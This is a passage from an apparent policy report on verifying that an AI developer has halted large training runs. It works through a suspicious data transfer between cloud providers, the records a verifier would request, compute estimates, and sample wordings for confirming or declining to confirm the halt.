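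On day 52, Provider B reports sending 6 terabytes to Provider D, and Provider D reports receiving the same amount. The developer has announced no model delivery. Its largest model takes up 2 terabytes, so 6 terabytes is about what it would send if it moved a training run.

| Innocent explanation | Next record to request | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delivered three registered models and forgot to announce them | A hash of each file received | All three match registered models |
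| It copied a data set for use after the halt | A list of files, with a random selection opened inside the developer's secure area | Text, images or code, and no weights |
| It made a backup of logs or customer records | The backup schedule and traffic records from before the halt | Similar transfers at regular intervals |

A data set could easily be this large. OpenAI has built a large indexed collection of stored web content so that its models can train without access to the open internet, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). A developer with a collection like that would have good reason to copy it to wherever it planned to train next.

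The verifier should first check that the two providers' traffic records agree on when the data moved as well as how much. Heim and colleagues note that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes bill for it, so there may also be an invoice that the developer can't alter.

How long the verifier can wait depends on whether the 50,000 switched-off H100-equivalents at Provider D stay off after the transfer. If they started training, they could complete 10^25 operations in about three days at 8-bit speed. If the meters show that they are still off, only D's 2,000 unexplained H100-equivalents remain in doubt. These could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations by day 90, so the verifier can give the developer perhaps a week to produce the files.

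The verifier should withhold confirmation immediately if unexplained activity falls at Provider B and rises at Provider D, because moving a run would produce that pattern. It should do the same if similar transfers start going back and forth between the two providers. If the developer refuses to identify the files, the verifier should withhold confirmation at the end of the week even if activity at D stays low, since an unregistered checkpoint would be evidence that training had already taken place.

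### Day 90: the finding

On day 90, the verifier collects the last signed statements, recalculates the ledger from the first hour and publishes a finding. The providers keep recording until the hour of the restart. A good model for the finding's wording is the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, on which Apollo Research will report on OpenAI. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess, and may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

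The verifier can confirm the halt without qualification only if the largest run that could have escaped is smaller than the smallest run the terms forbid. In this example, the strict upper limit is 2.8 × 10^26 operations, so the terms would have to forbid only runs of 3 × 10^26 or more. Every company that the verifier asked about undeclared capacity must also have replied. The finding could then read:

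> We confirm the halt. We found no training run of 3 × 10^26 operations or more by the developer from [hour, date] to [hour, date]. It rented 1.8 million H100-equivalents from five providers. We asked [number] other companies whether they supplied it, and all said they did not. We could not explain the use of 18,000 H100-equivalents, which could have performed at most 2.8 × 10^26 operations. No discrepancy remains open.

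Under the model terms, which forbid nearly all training, the same evidence supports a weaker finding. It has to give the size of run that the verifier could not rule out and the speed it assumed:

> We confirm the halt with the following limits. On the machines listed, the developer did not complete a training run larger than 1.1 × 10^26 operations, assuming hidden training ran at no more than 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed. We cannot rule out smaller runs, including fine-tuning. [Number] companies with up to [number] H100-equivalents did not reply, and the 1.1 × 10^26 figure excludes their capacity. The developer attributed a rise in load at Provider A on day 31 to safety monitoring. Its logs and the provider's power readings support this explanation. We could not assess [questions].

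If the developer never explained the rise at Provider A, the extra machines could have performed about 10^26 operations by day 90 in addition to the standing remainder. The verifier should then decline to confirm the halt and say which record was missing:

> We cannot confirm the halt. From day 31, about 25,000 H100-equivalents at Provider A did work that the developer has not explained. These machines could have performed about 10^26 operations by day 90. We asked for [records] on day 33 and have not received them. We have not established that the developer trained a model on these machines.
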